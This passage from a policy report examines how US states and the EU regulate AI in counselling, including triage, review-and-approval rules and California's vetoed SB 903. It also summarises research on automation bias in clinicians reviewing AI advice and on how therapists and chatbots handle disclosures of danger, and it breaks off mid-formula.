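The triage row is nearly empty, although triage may matter more than any other decision in the table to a person waiting for help. A counsellor who dislikes a drafted plan can rewrite it at the next session, but if software wrongly puts someone at the back of the queue, no counsellor has met them yet, so nobody can notice the mistake.

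Colorado's House Bill 26-1195 allows AI to take part in therapeutic communication only when the provider, the AI and the client are all interacting in real time, according to a second National Law Review article. A therapist could use a chatbot with a client during a session, but could not give it to the client to use alone at home. The law does not cover guided meditation, mood monitoring and other wellness tools if they conspicuously state that they are no substitute for clinical care and do not diagnose or treat a disorder. Developers could therefore avoid the law by calling an app for anxious people a wellness tool and adding the notice.

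Law firms have reported different start dates for the Colorado law. The article gives 12 August 2026, which fits the state's usual rule that new laws take effect once ninety days have passed since the legislative session ended.

Rhode Island forbids therapists, with limited exceptions, to use AI to "determine" recommendations or treatment plans. The scope of this rule depends on what counts as determining. If a tool drafts a plan and a therapist rewrites it, the tool may not have determined anything, in which case the rule is close to the one in Illinois. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026), in the version the House passed, gave mental health professionals a "clinical responsibility" that includes the duty to review and approve. Tennessee regulates only what people claim about a tool. A company may not present its AI as a therapist, but the statute has none of the limits on use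 found in Nevada or Colorado.

When Dana's counsellor plans six sessions, an insurer may have to agree to pay for them, a decision that clients seldom see. Alabama, California, Colorado, Georgia, Indiana, Iowa and Nebraska have passed laws that bar health plans from using AI to make clinical decisions without a clinician's involvement, though some have yet to take effect. Colorado will also forbid health plans to pay for psychotherapy provided by AI. This may restrain AI therapy more than a rule about advertising would, because few companies can build a large clinical service that no insurer will cover.

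### California's vetoed bill

California came close to adopting a law that explicitly mentioned triage. State Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego, introduced Senate Bill 903 in January 2026. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) show that the bill began as a near copy of the Illinois Act. It kept that Act's title to the end, but its contents changed considerably.

In June the bill flatly barred AI from detecting emotions and from assessing how urgently a person needed therapy. It also had a serious gap, which legislative staff described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July. The draft limited the "use" of AI but defined use as administrative and supplementary support, so by implication the limits did not cover handing therapy over to AI entirely.

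The July amendments added the words "without review and approval by a licensed professional" to the whole list of prohibitions. According to a summary prepared for the August meeting of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses counsellors, clinical social workers and family therapists, the amended bill would let AI make therapeutic decisions and detect mental states with a professional's approval. Senator Steve Padilla still described the bill in stronger terms, saying in his office's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* that AI could be a tool for professionals but "cannot be the professional itself".

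GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces the final text. A professional would have had to review and approve any therapeutic decision, recommendation, assessment result, diagnosis, treatment plan, detection of emotions or triage that came from AI. The same condition applied to AI's therapeutic conversations with clients, unless the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the tool for that use and it complied with federal health privacy law. The bill would also have barred companies from advertising companion chatbots as therapy, required consent before AI recorded a session, and divided responsibility between clinicians and their employers. Unlike the Illinois Act, it covered psychiatrists.

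The rule on screening caused the most trouble. Software could give a client a standard questionnaire, add up the score and send it to a professional without prior approval, but it needed a licensed professional's approval to use the answers to assess how urgently the client needed help. In Dana's case, a program could have sent her score of 14 to the clinic, but a licensed professional would have had to approve moving her up the queue because of her answer to the ninth question. The bill did not make clear whether a professional could approve a triage system once for all clients, which one psychologist could do in an afternoon, or had to look at every form and approve each result.

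Four organisations sponsored the bill: the state's associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers, and the National Union of Healthcare Workers. The Los Angeles Times' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) reported that the union had complained to state regulators that the health provider Kaiser Permanente was using an automated algorithm to triage mental health patients. It also reported that Padilla and his supporters wanted to protect licensed professionals from displacement by AI. That aim is legitimate, but it is different from protecting clients.

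The technology lobby TechNet, the telehealth company Teladoc, the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. TechNet's California director, Robert Boykin, said the bill put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help patients reach care faster, at a time when every county in the state was short of behavioural health workers. The hospital and medical associations argued that licensing law already forbade AI to practise psychotherapy, so the bill would add little protection while restricting useful screening and scheduling tools.

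Legislators were nearly unanimous. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records votes of 74 to 1 in the Assembly on 30 August and 40 to 0 in the Senate the next day, although Padilla's press release gives the Assembly vote as 71 to 4.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. He supported its aim and invited a narrower version, but thought it was so broad that it would harm clinical tools not meant to replace therapy. The National Law Review quotes his objection to "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval". He was right that the text could require this, at least if professionals had to approve each case. The sponsors could reply that deciding how urgently a distressed person needs help is never routine. Neither side had measured how many people would be harmed by approval delays, or how many by wrong automatic decisions.

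Newsom also signed Assembly Bill 1979, a partly overlapping bill that applies to health care in general and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, health facilities, clinics and physicians must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent clinical judgment whenever AI output informs a patient's care. They may not use AI to independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. Violations count as unprofessional conduct, which the licensing boards can punish.

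AB 1979 is looser than SB 903 because no one has to approve each output, but it is stricter in requiring independent judgment. A clinician can review and approve a plan without having thought about the case herself. A board can't easily check whether she used her own judgment, though it can check whether she clicked "approve".

The veto left earlier Californian rules in place. A 2025 law, AB 489, forbids developers to suggest, in an AI product's advertising or through its behaviour, that its advice comes from a licensed human such as a psychologist. But no Californian law requires a psychologist to approve what a general chatbot tells someone about their depression.

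Padilla has not yet reintroduced the bill but has said he will in the 2027–28 session, which convenes on 7 December 2026. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so a different governor will decide on any new version.

### The European Union's rule about design

American states mostly regulate what therapists and companies do with a finished tool. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies earlier, requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence or to miss what the machine did not flag.

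Article 14 does not reserve diagnoses or treatment plans for humans. It requires oversight to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so not every high-risk tool needs human-in-the-loop control. A clinic could comply by using a human-on-the-loop arrangement if its staff were able to step in.

The article applies only to tools that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and therapy tools can enter that class in two main ways. Under medical device law, software meant to inform diagnosis or treatment usually counts as a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment, and AI in such a device is high-risk. The Act also lists sensitive uses that can make a tool high-risk, including emotion recognition and triage of emergency patients, which is narrower than sorting a counselling clinic's waiting list.

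The EU defines emotion recognition more narrowly than Illinois does, covering only systems that infer feelings or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A program that finds signs of despair in typed messages is outside the definition, though it could still be high-risk as a medical device. AI scribes that only transcribe and summarise, and general chatbots with no medical purpose, will often not be classed as high-risk.

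None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, a European therapist who wants a tool built to Article 14's standard will have to ask for it in the contract.

### What the professions ask for

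Professional bodies can ask for things that a legislature would struggle to define. In its 2025 ethical guidance on AI in health care, the American Psychological Association asks psychologists to use AI to support their judgment, to evaluate its output critically and to remain responsible for the final decision. This is closer to the independent judgment in AB 1979 than to review and approval. The guidance carries no fines, but it may help a licensing board decide what counts as competent practice.

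The association has also pressed for rules on companies. In December 2024 it wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, about entertainment chatbots that present themselves as therapists. It worried that licensing law may not cover them because they aren't human, and argued that the bans on falsely claiming to be a psychologist should apply to them. The letter partly answers the hospitals and doctors who told California's legislators that existing law was enough. If the country's main psychological association doubted that licensing law covered chatbots, a statute that removed the doubt was worth having. AB 489 has since removed it in California for claims about who is giving the advice.

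California's associations of psychologists and family therapists jointly supported SB 903, arguing that AI lacks the training, clinical judgment and ethical accountability of a licensed clinician and can't reliably recognise a crisis. They praised the bill for keeping "a human in the loop". The final text did so only in part, in this report's narrower sense of the term, because it would have let a tool with federal clearance talk to clients without anyone approving its replies.

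Doctors and therapists thus took opposite sides on the bill. Both agreed that AI should not replace clinical decisions, but the medical association regarded screening software as an aid to clinicians, whereas the therapists' groups regarded triage as part of the clinicians' own work. A professional body's support for "human oversight" is therefore hard to interpret unless the body says which decisions it means.

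Counsellors in Britain do not need a state licence. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy can discipline or expel its members under its ethical framework, but it has no such power over counsellors who never joined.

### One tool in three states

Suppose Dana's counsellor uses a tool that drafts treatment plans from session notes and flags clients whose notes and messages suggest low mood. The counsellor works first in Nevada, then in Illinois, then in Colorado.

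In Nevada, the therapist has to switch off both the plan drafting and the mood assessment because they go beyond administrative work. Carefully reviewing the results herself would not make either use lawful. She could still use the tool to book appointments. She might well lose useful help, as therapists are poor at noticing which of their clients are getting worse.

In Illinois she may use the drafted plan once she has reviewed and approved it. She may not use the flag for low mood, because the Act forbids AI to detect mental states even if a professional checks the result. Turning off the flag may not be enough. To draft a plan for depression, the tool has to infer from the notes that Dana is depressed, which looks much like detecting a mental state. The Act may therefore forbid a step needed to produce a plan it appears to permit. Her safest course is to make the diagnosis herself, enter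 it, and ask the tool only for a matching plan.

In Colorado she may use both functions, but she must review and approve the plan and check the flag as she would any other output. No rule bars the tool from looking for low mood. However, she may not let it respond to low mood by starting a therapeutic conversation with Dana on a Sunday night, unless she joins the conversation herself.

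## Does a counsellor's review catch bad AI advice?

Illinois and Colorado let an AI tool draft a treatment plan as long as a licensed professional reviews and approves it. The review protects the client only if the professional notices when the plan is bad. Whether they notice depends on how often the tool is wrong, what its mistakes look like, and how people behave when they have already been given a fluent answer. Most of the research on that last factor has studied doctors.

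### How good is the advice?

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models from eight developers on 19 mental health cases. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to 2026 releases such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Seventeen cases described conditions such as panic disorder, bulimia and first-episode schizophrenia. The other two, one of ordinary stress and one of grief three weeks after a spouse's death, were controls in which the person probably needed little or no treatment.

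The researchers wrote each case in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative, and a person describing themselves. They followed each version with one of five questions. One was an open question about what the model would recommend, and the others asked about medication, therapy, procedures such as brain stimulation, and apps. They ran every combination three times and collected 35,055 answers.

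The audit has no answer key because experts disagree about what suits many of these patients. As a partial substitute, 29 of the models also rated long lists of treatments for the same cases, from −3 (harmful) to +3 (an excellent first choice). The ratings and recommendations mostly agree, and the most frequent recommendations were conventional, such as cognitive behavioural therapy for generalised anxiety. When the question was open, 239 treatments appeared in at least 5% of the answers for a case, and only 8 of them had an average rating below zero. When the question named a type of treatment, 136 of 777 had an average rating below zero. A counsellor who asks whether any medication would help is therefore more likely to be offered a poor first choice than one who asks what to do.

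Most of those poor first choices came with conditions that make the advice defensible if the counsellor reads the whole sentence. Of 541 answers that mentioned benzodiazepines (sedatives that can cause dependence) for generalised anxiety, 539 included a warning, a time limit or a statement that other drugs should be tried first.

The models' answers depended heavily on who asked. Models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to caregivers and patients, but in 66% of answers to clinicians. Clinicians also got bolder and more detailed advice. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, models suggested the antipsychotics aripiprazole and risperidone to clinicians in 85% of answers to the open question and 83% of answers to the medication question, against 13 to 19% of answers to everyone else. On the open question about binge-eating disorder, models recommended lisdexamfetamine, the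 only drug the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for the condition, in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% to caregivers and 18% to patients.

Part of this gap may come from how often each version named the diagnosis rather than from who was asking. The clinician's version named it in all 17 conditions, the caregiver's in only six and the patient's in seven. The models also rated lisdexamfetamine below zero for bulimia, anorexia and bipolar disorder, where it carries serious risks. A counsellor who enters the wrong eating disorder may therefore get a confident recommendation for a harmful drug.

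Flathers and colleagues did not test whether the models could work out the diagnosis from a messy account, which is where Dana's tool went wrong. When told plainly that someone was recently bereaved, the models made fairly few suggestions, averaging 5.0 on the open question compared with 11.8 across all cases. But Dana's tool had already classed her grief as depression. The audit suggests that a competent model would then have produced a sensible plan for depression, with nothing in it to make a reviewer suspicious.

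### Following bad advice, and missing what the tool left out

Automation bias covers two errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls them commission (following wrong advice) and omission (missing what the tool left out). Dana's counsellor would have made an error of commission if she had accepted the depression diagnosis after hearing about the bereavement. Signing the draft note without noticing that it left out the drinking would have been an error of omission.

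*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, that tested whether physicians follow incorrect AI advice. The researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. They could read ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. Half the physicians got unaltered suggestions, while the other half got suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

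Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given tampered advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group given tampered advice also named the right leading diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases against 90.5%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot. Half of the cases in the tampered-advice group came with sound advice, so the loss on the other half was presumably larger than the average suggests.

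The course did not make these physicians immune to bad AI advice. Whether it helped at all is unknown, because the trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning.

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes in detail, had a more dramatic result. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so the results are evidence about people, not about current AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did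 better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A tool in real use would make far fewer errors, and the readers knew that no patient depended on their answers.

Omission errors, in which a reviewer misses a problem because the AI didn't flag it, have been studied less. They may matter more for counselling, because nothing on the screen prompts the counsellor to look again. Sánchez cites an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the readers seem to have assumed that an unmarked image showed no cancer. A counsellor could easily assume that a client without a risk flag is not at risk.

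People also follow bad advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when the researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to an AI. A confident clinical supervisor might mislead a trainee just as badly as an AI tool would, but would probably mislead fewer trainees.

### Would therapists do any better?

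The results of the physicians' trial and the mammography experiment don't transfer directly to therapy. The radiologists had an image and the physicians had a page of text, whereas Dana's counsellor has met her, can ask her more questions, and can change the plan at the third session. This should make bad advice easier to resist. But a mammogram has a correct rating, and a biopsy can eventually show a radiologist that her rating was wrong. A client on the wrong plan may stop coming, and the counsellor may never learn why.

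Researchers appear not to have published any experiment testing how much faulty AI advice talk therapists or counselling trainees catch, though many state laws depend on the answer. The nearest study is about medication. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician handled five cases alone and twelve with a simulated AI recommendation, which was wrong a third of the time. Five senior specialists had scored 24 drugs for each patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst.

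The clinicians' average score was 0.357 without advice and 0.299 with a wrong recommendation, though they felt about as confident in both cases. With a correct recommendation they scored 0.384, which was not significantly better than with no advice. The scores were low partly because choosing an antidepressant is hard, but on these numbers the tool could do harm and gave no clear benefit.

Knowing about the technology did not obviously protect them. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Greater familiarity was also associated with slightly lower accuracy and slightly higher confidence. This raises doubts about the self-trust of the therapists interviewed in *Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*, who trusted themselves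 to use generative AI responsibly but not clients or less experienced colleagues. They may be right about themselves, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Reviewers can also accept advice they doubt. In a small experiment, mostly with nurses, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

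In one study, *CAIA in Practice*, Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues (2026) had 34 professional counsellors in Germany use an AI assistant for four weeks of email counselling, with trained students playing the clients. The assistant summarised messages, mapped the client's relationships, and suggested hypotheses and next steps. The counsellors noticed many mistakes. They complained that the AI "entered information with no basis in the message content", overlooked crucial facts and gave people the wrong roles in the relationship map. They made 58 comments, of which 33 were negative.

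However, the researchers didn't count the errors that the counsellors failed to notice, so the study gives no catch rate. Errors might slip through in the suggested next steps and the hypotheses, which the counsellors opened most often and which are also the hardest outputs to check. Anyone who reads the email can see that the AI has mistaken the client's sister for her mother, but a shaky theory about why the two of them quarrel is much harder to catch.

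### Rejecting good advice

A reviewer can also make the result worse by overruling a tool that was right. In the antidepressant experiment, someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 0.667, nearly double what the clinicians scored when they saw the recommendations. The clinicians missed most of the benefit by being cautious. Their caution was reasonable, though, since Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians couldn't learn which ones to trust.

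A therapist who knows that a draft came from software may mark it down for that reason alone. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists compared psychological advice from an AI with advice from human experts, without knowing which was which. They couldn't reliably tell the two apart, and on average they preferred the AI's advice. Yet about 94% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written.

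If a counsellor catches a fixed share of an AI tool's errors, the more accurate the tool is, the less good advice she can wrongly reject before her review stops helping. Suppose a tool gives sound advice in 90 cases out of 100, and she catches and corrects six of the ten bad ones. She improves on the tool only if she wrongly rejects fewer than six of the 90 good ones. If the tool is right in 95 cases and she still catches 60% of the errors, three wrongful rejections cancel out the benefit of her review.

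This sum gives every error equal weight, but catching one overlooked suicide risk matters more than avoiding several needless changes to a homework exercise. The sum still explains why adding a competent human to a competent tool doesn't always produce a better result.

### Do a human and an AI do better together?

The best evidence again comes from medicine, and it is mixed. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians working with an AI did better than those using conventional resources, though they did not clearly beat the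 AI alone.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a similar pattern in dermatology. Forty-six physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the study's counts imply that the AI's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have been more accurate if they had always accepted it.

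Steigerwald and colleagues report that HAILEY, a tool that suggests more empathic wording to peer supporters, raised the empathy of their conversations with people in distress by 19.6%. This suggests that a helper can do better with a tool than without one. It doesn't show that a helper and a tool together do better than the tool alone, and no study seems to have shown that for counselling.

People and AI can work well together in breast screening. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard two human readers, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. Sánchez suggests that screening differs from diagnosis mainly because the AI's output is easier to check. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in seconds, while a physician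 checking a diagnosis has to redo most of the reasoning behind it.

No one has tested this explanation directly, but it fits what the German counsellors caught. If it is right, review should work reasonably well for an AI scribe's draft, at least for what the draft contains, because the counsellor can compare each line with the transcript. Review should work badly for a diagnosis or a treatment plan, the outputs the laws single out for review.

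### Will reviewers lose the skill they need?

A counsellor can catch a bad formulation only if she can still produce a good one herself, and after two years of editing AI drafts she may no longer be able to. The only direct evidence is a single study of colonoscopy. Sánchez describes 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced an AI detection tool. The share of procedures in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% before to 22.4% after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the drop.

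People may also learn to repeat a tool's mistakes. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, volunteers who classified images for a pretend medical diagnosis with help from a biased AI kept making its mistakes when they later did the task without it.

For therapy, there are only arguments so far, not data. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* warns that therapists who lightly edit AI notes instead of writing their own may remember their cases less well. Its greater concern is that trainees may never learn to form their own hypotheses if a suggestion is always available. That seems plausible, and trainees are also the least able to recognise a poor suggestion.

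There are two reasons to worry less about therapists losing skills by relying on AI. Therapists are already poor at predicting which clients will deteriorate, so they have little skill to lose at that task. A tool can also prompt thought as well as replace it. In a study by Steigerwald and colleagues, counsellors kept returning to the AI's hypotheses even though they criticised them more often than they praised them. The researchers take this as a sign that arguing with the AI was useful in itself.

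### Making review work better

The most popular remedy is for the counsellor to form her own view before she sees the AI's. Someone who has already committed to an answer should be less inclined to accept a wrong one from the AI, a rationale that *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* sets out for people judging whether defendants are guilty.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer gives partial protection at best. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays answered first. Correct feedback then raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, but wrong feedback still lowered it by 4.8 points, and by 9.6 among students. The dermatology physicians also answered first. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases. Overall, after seeing the AI's answer, they corrected 110 errors and changed 23 correct answers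 to wrong ones. That is a net improvement, but not for the patients in those 23 cases. Neither study compared this order with showing the AI's answer first. *AI Consilium* reports that both orders led to better results than conventional resources in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

A counsellor who judges the case before consulting the AI should keep her view out of the prompt. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) compared how models diagnosed 61 cases alone, after helpful input from an expert, and after misleading input. The input could lead the models toward either accurate or harmful recommendations. If Dana's counsellor types that she suspects grief and asks whether the tool agrees, she will learn very little from its agreement.

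A counsellor can easily form her own view of a treatment plan before she sees the AI's, because she has usually reached an opinion by the end of the session. Writing her own note first would defeat the purpose of a tool meant to save her from writing it. She could, however, jot down the three things the note must contain before she opens the draft. Nobody has tested this, but it is meant to catch omissions, and it would probably have caught the missing mention of drinking.

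Another idea is to make the tool show its reasons, but this often doesn't help. When Jacobs and colleagues paired a wrong recommendation with a list of the patient details behind it, clinicians scored 0.262, their worst result in the experiment. Citing sources can also backfire. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians who had started with the right answer gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they saw no support.

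Therapists in *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* said knowing where the data came from helped them trust the AI. But increasing trust is the wrong goal, because it can also make bad advice harder to resist. In an experiment with dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that those who trusted the system more were quicker to adopt its correct advice and slower to resist its wrong advice. Linking each line of a summary to the client's own words is still useful if the counsellor opens the links.

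The remedy with the best experimental support is a warning about the specific case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases, three of them with planted errors. One group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light that combined ratings from three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. The traffic light also depends on the models making different mistakes. In the *Curbside Chatbots* audit, models from rival developers often recommended the same treatment, so they may well make the same mistakes.

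Roca and colleagues recommend active editing, in which the counsellor must confirm or rewrite each important part of a draft instead of clicking "approve" once. No trial seems to have tested whether this catches more errors. Careless approval takes more work this way, but a counsellor who skims can confirm six boxes almost as fast as one. Having the counsellor write the diagnosis and her reasons herself would be a stronger check, because she can't do that without thinking about the case, but it would also use up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

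Overrides, the occasions when a professional rejects or changes what the tool proposed, are easy to record. Sánchez lists override rates as a possible safety indicator but calls this a proposal that still needs testing. The rates are hard to interpret. A rate of zero, like that of the psychologist who checked the AI messages for Hlynsson and colleagues, could mean that the drafts were all fine or that the checking was superficial. Recording the reason for each decision would help. Sánchez cites the ethicist Sokol, who wants clinicians to be able to justify accepting or rejecting AI advice by some reason other than that the system produced it.

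A clinic could test this more directly by planting known errors in drafts and seeing whether the reviewer catches them. Most of the experiments above used this method to measure automation bias, but there seems to be no evidence yet on whether routine use makes counsellors more careful. It also takes many planted errors to estimate one counsellor's miss rate. A counsellor who catches ten out of ten could still be missing as many as a quarter of such errors, since someone with a 26% miss rate would catch ten in a row about 5% of the time.

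The planted mistakes must never end up in a real client's record, so a clinic would do best to use invented clients. Some of the mistakes should be omissions, because a draft note that leaves out a client's nightly drinking is a harder and more useful test than one that gets her age wrong.

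## Who decides what happens after a client discloses danger, abuse or a secret?

A sensitive disclosure is something a client reveals that may call for protection, reporting or secrecy, such as a threat of violence, suicidal intent, abuse or a confession. Some disclosures leave far less time to act than a poor treatment plan, which a counsellor can correct at a later session. If a client types at midnight that she is driving to her ex-husband's house with a knife, somebody has minutes to work out whether she means it and whom to tell. Law and professional codes fix part of the therapist's response in advance, but they leave more to the therapist's judgement than many clients realise.

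### What the rules fix and what they leave open

A therapist normally keeps what a client tells her confidential. The best-known exception arose from a killing in California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

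In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This might mean warning the victim or calling the police.

Other courts and legislatures have widened or narrowed a therapist's duty to potential victims. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, though a California appeal court ruled in 2004 that a threat passed on by a patient's relative could count. Washington's Supreme Court extended the duty in 2016 to foreseeable victims whom the patient never named. The Texas Supreme Court refused in 1999 to create a duty to warn, so therapists there may tell the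 police about a threat but are not required to.

Therapists have less discretion when they suspect child abuse. Every American state requires certain professionals, usually including therapists, to report their suspicions, even without proof. When a client is suicidal, the law generally lets a therapist break confidentiality to prevent serious harm, but she has no formula for deciding when the risk is that serious. Many people who think about suicide never attempt it, and if a counsellor calls an ambulance at every mention, some clients will stop disclosing these thoughts.

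| Disclosure | Usually fixed by rule | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Threat against someone else | In many states, a duty to protect | Whether the threat is serious, and often how to protect the victim |
| Suspected child abuse | The duty to report, the agency and the deadline | Whether the facts justify suspicion; what to tell the client first |
| Suicidal thoughts | The legal conditions for holding someone in hospital | How great the danger is; whether to involve family, police or a hospital |
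| A secret that signals no danger | Confidentiality (absolute for a Catholic priest after confession) | Whether to encourage the client to tell someone |

The people who wrote these rules assumed that a professional would hear the disclosure. Suppose Dana types to her clinic's between-session tool on Sunday morning that her brother-in-law beats her nephew. If she told her counsellor this in a session in California, the counsellor would have to phone the authorities immediately and send a written report within 36 hours. The tool has no such duty, and usually neither do the developer's staff. If the counsellor first reads the conversation on Monday, her deadline probably starts then. A licensing board might still ask why a clinic that invited clients to write at night had nobody reading their messages. The courts don't appear to have settled the point.

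### Noticing the disclosure

Before a disclosure to a tool leads to help, the software must detect it, classify it and notify someone, and then a person must assess the client and act. In the Tarasoff case, the psychologist recognised the danger and notified the police, but the process failed when the officers assessed the client, Poddar.

Software has a clear advantage in detection because it reads every message at any hour, but the evidence on how well it recognises danger is less encouraging. The model in *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health* correctly identified the interviewer's techniques in 95.5% of 22 test sessions, but its accuracy at identifying risk was only 63.6% (95% confidence interval 40.8 to 84.6%). The sessions were screening interviews conducted by a virtual agent, so the result may not carry over to therapy. The researchers sensibly had the system skip its queue and alert a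 supervisor at once whenever suicidal thoughts or abuse came up, but this safeguard works only if the model notices them.

Studies often report a more impressive-looking number, the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with the condition above a randomly chosen person without it. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (Morgado, 2026) puts typical values at 0.80 to 0.88 when researchers test a model on data similar to what they built it with. A clinic can't work out from the AUC how many clients the tool will miss. For that it needs the sensitivity (the share of people at risk whom the tool flags) and the specificity (the share of everyone else whom it doesn't flag), both at the threshold it will use. Independent checks are also rare. Morgado reports that only 2% of studies on smartphone monitoring tested a model on data from elsewhere.

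OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, then give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. Some harmful content also got past the filter because the classifier, the program that sorts messages by risk, rated its severity too low.

OpenAI's newer models do better on its own tests. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, roughly 99% of responses followed the company's safety policies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. That is a large improvement, but a long conversation gives a model many chances to fail. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of breaching the policies, a conversation with 100 replies would have a 63% chance of containing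 at least one breach. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, so the real chance is likely to be lower.

An outside test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American watchdog Common Sense Media, produced less favourable results. The institute wrote 390 mental health prompts, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them called for a crisis response. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, ChatGPT gave a hotline number in 33% of those cases before OpenAI launched its teen version in August 2026, and the teen version did so in 23%. The share of replies that pointed to a specific medical or mental health professional also fell, from 68% to 58%. These figures measure how ChatGPT replied, which is what matters to a teenager in crisis, more than whether it detected danger, since a model can recognise danger and still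 not give a phone number.

### Deciding how serious it is

Classification means working out how urgent the danger is and who is in danger. The supervision system in *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health* does the first part with an explicit formula:

urgency = (0.40R + 0.35S + 0.25(1 − E)) × (1 + V)

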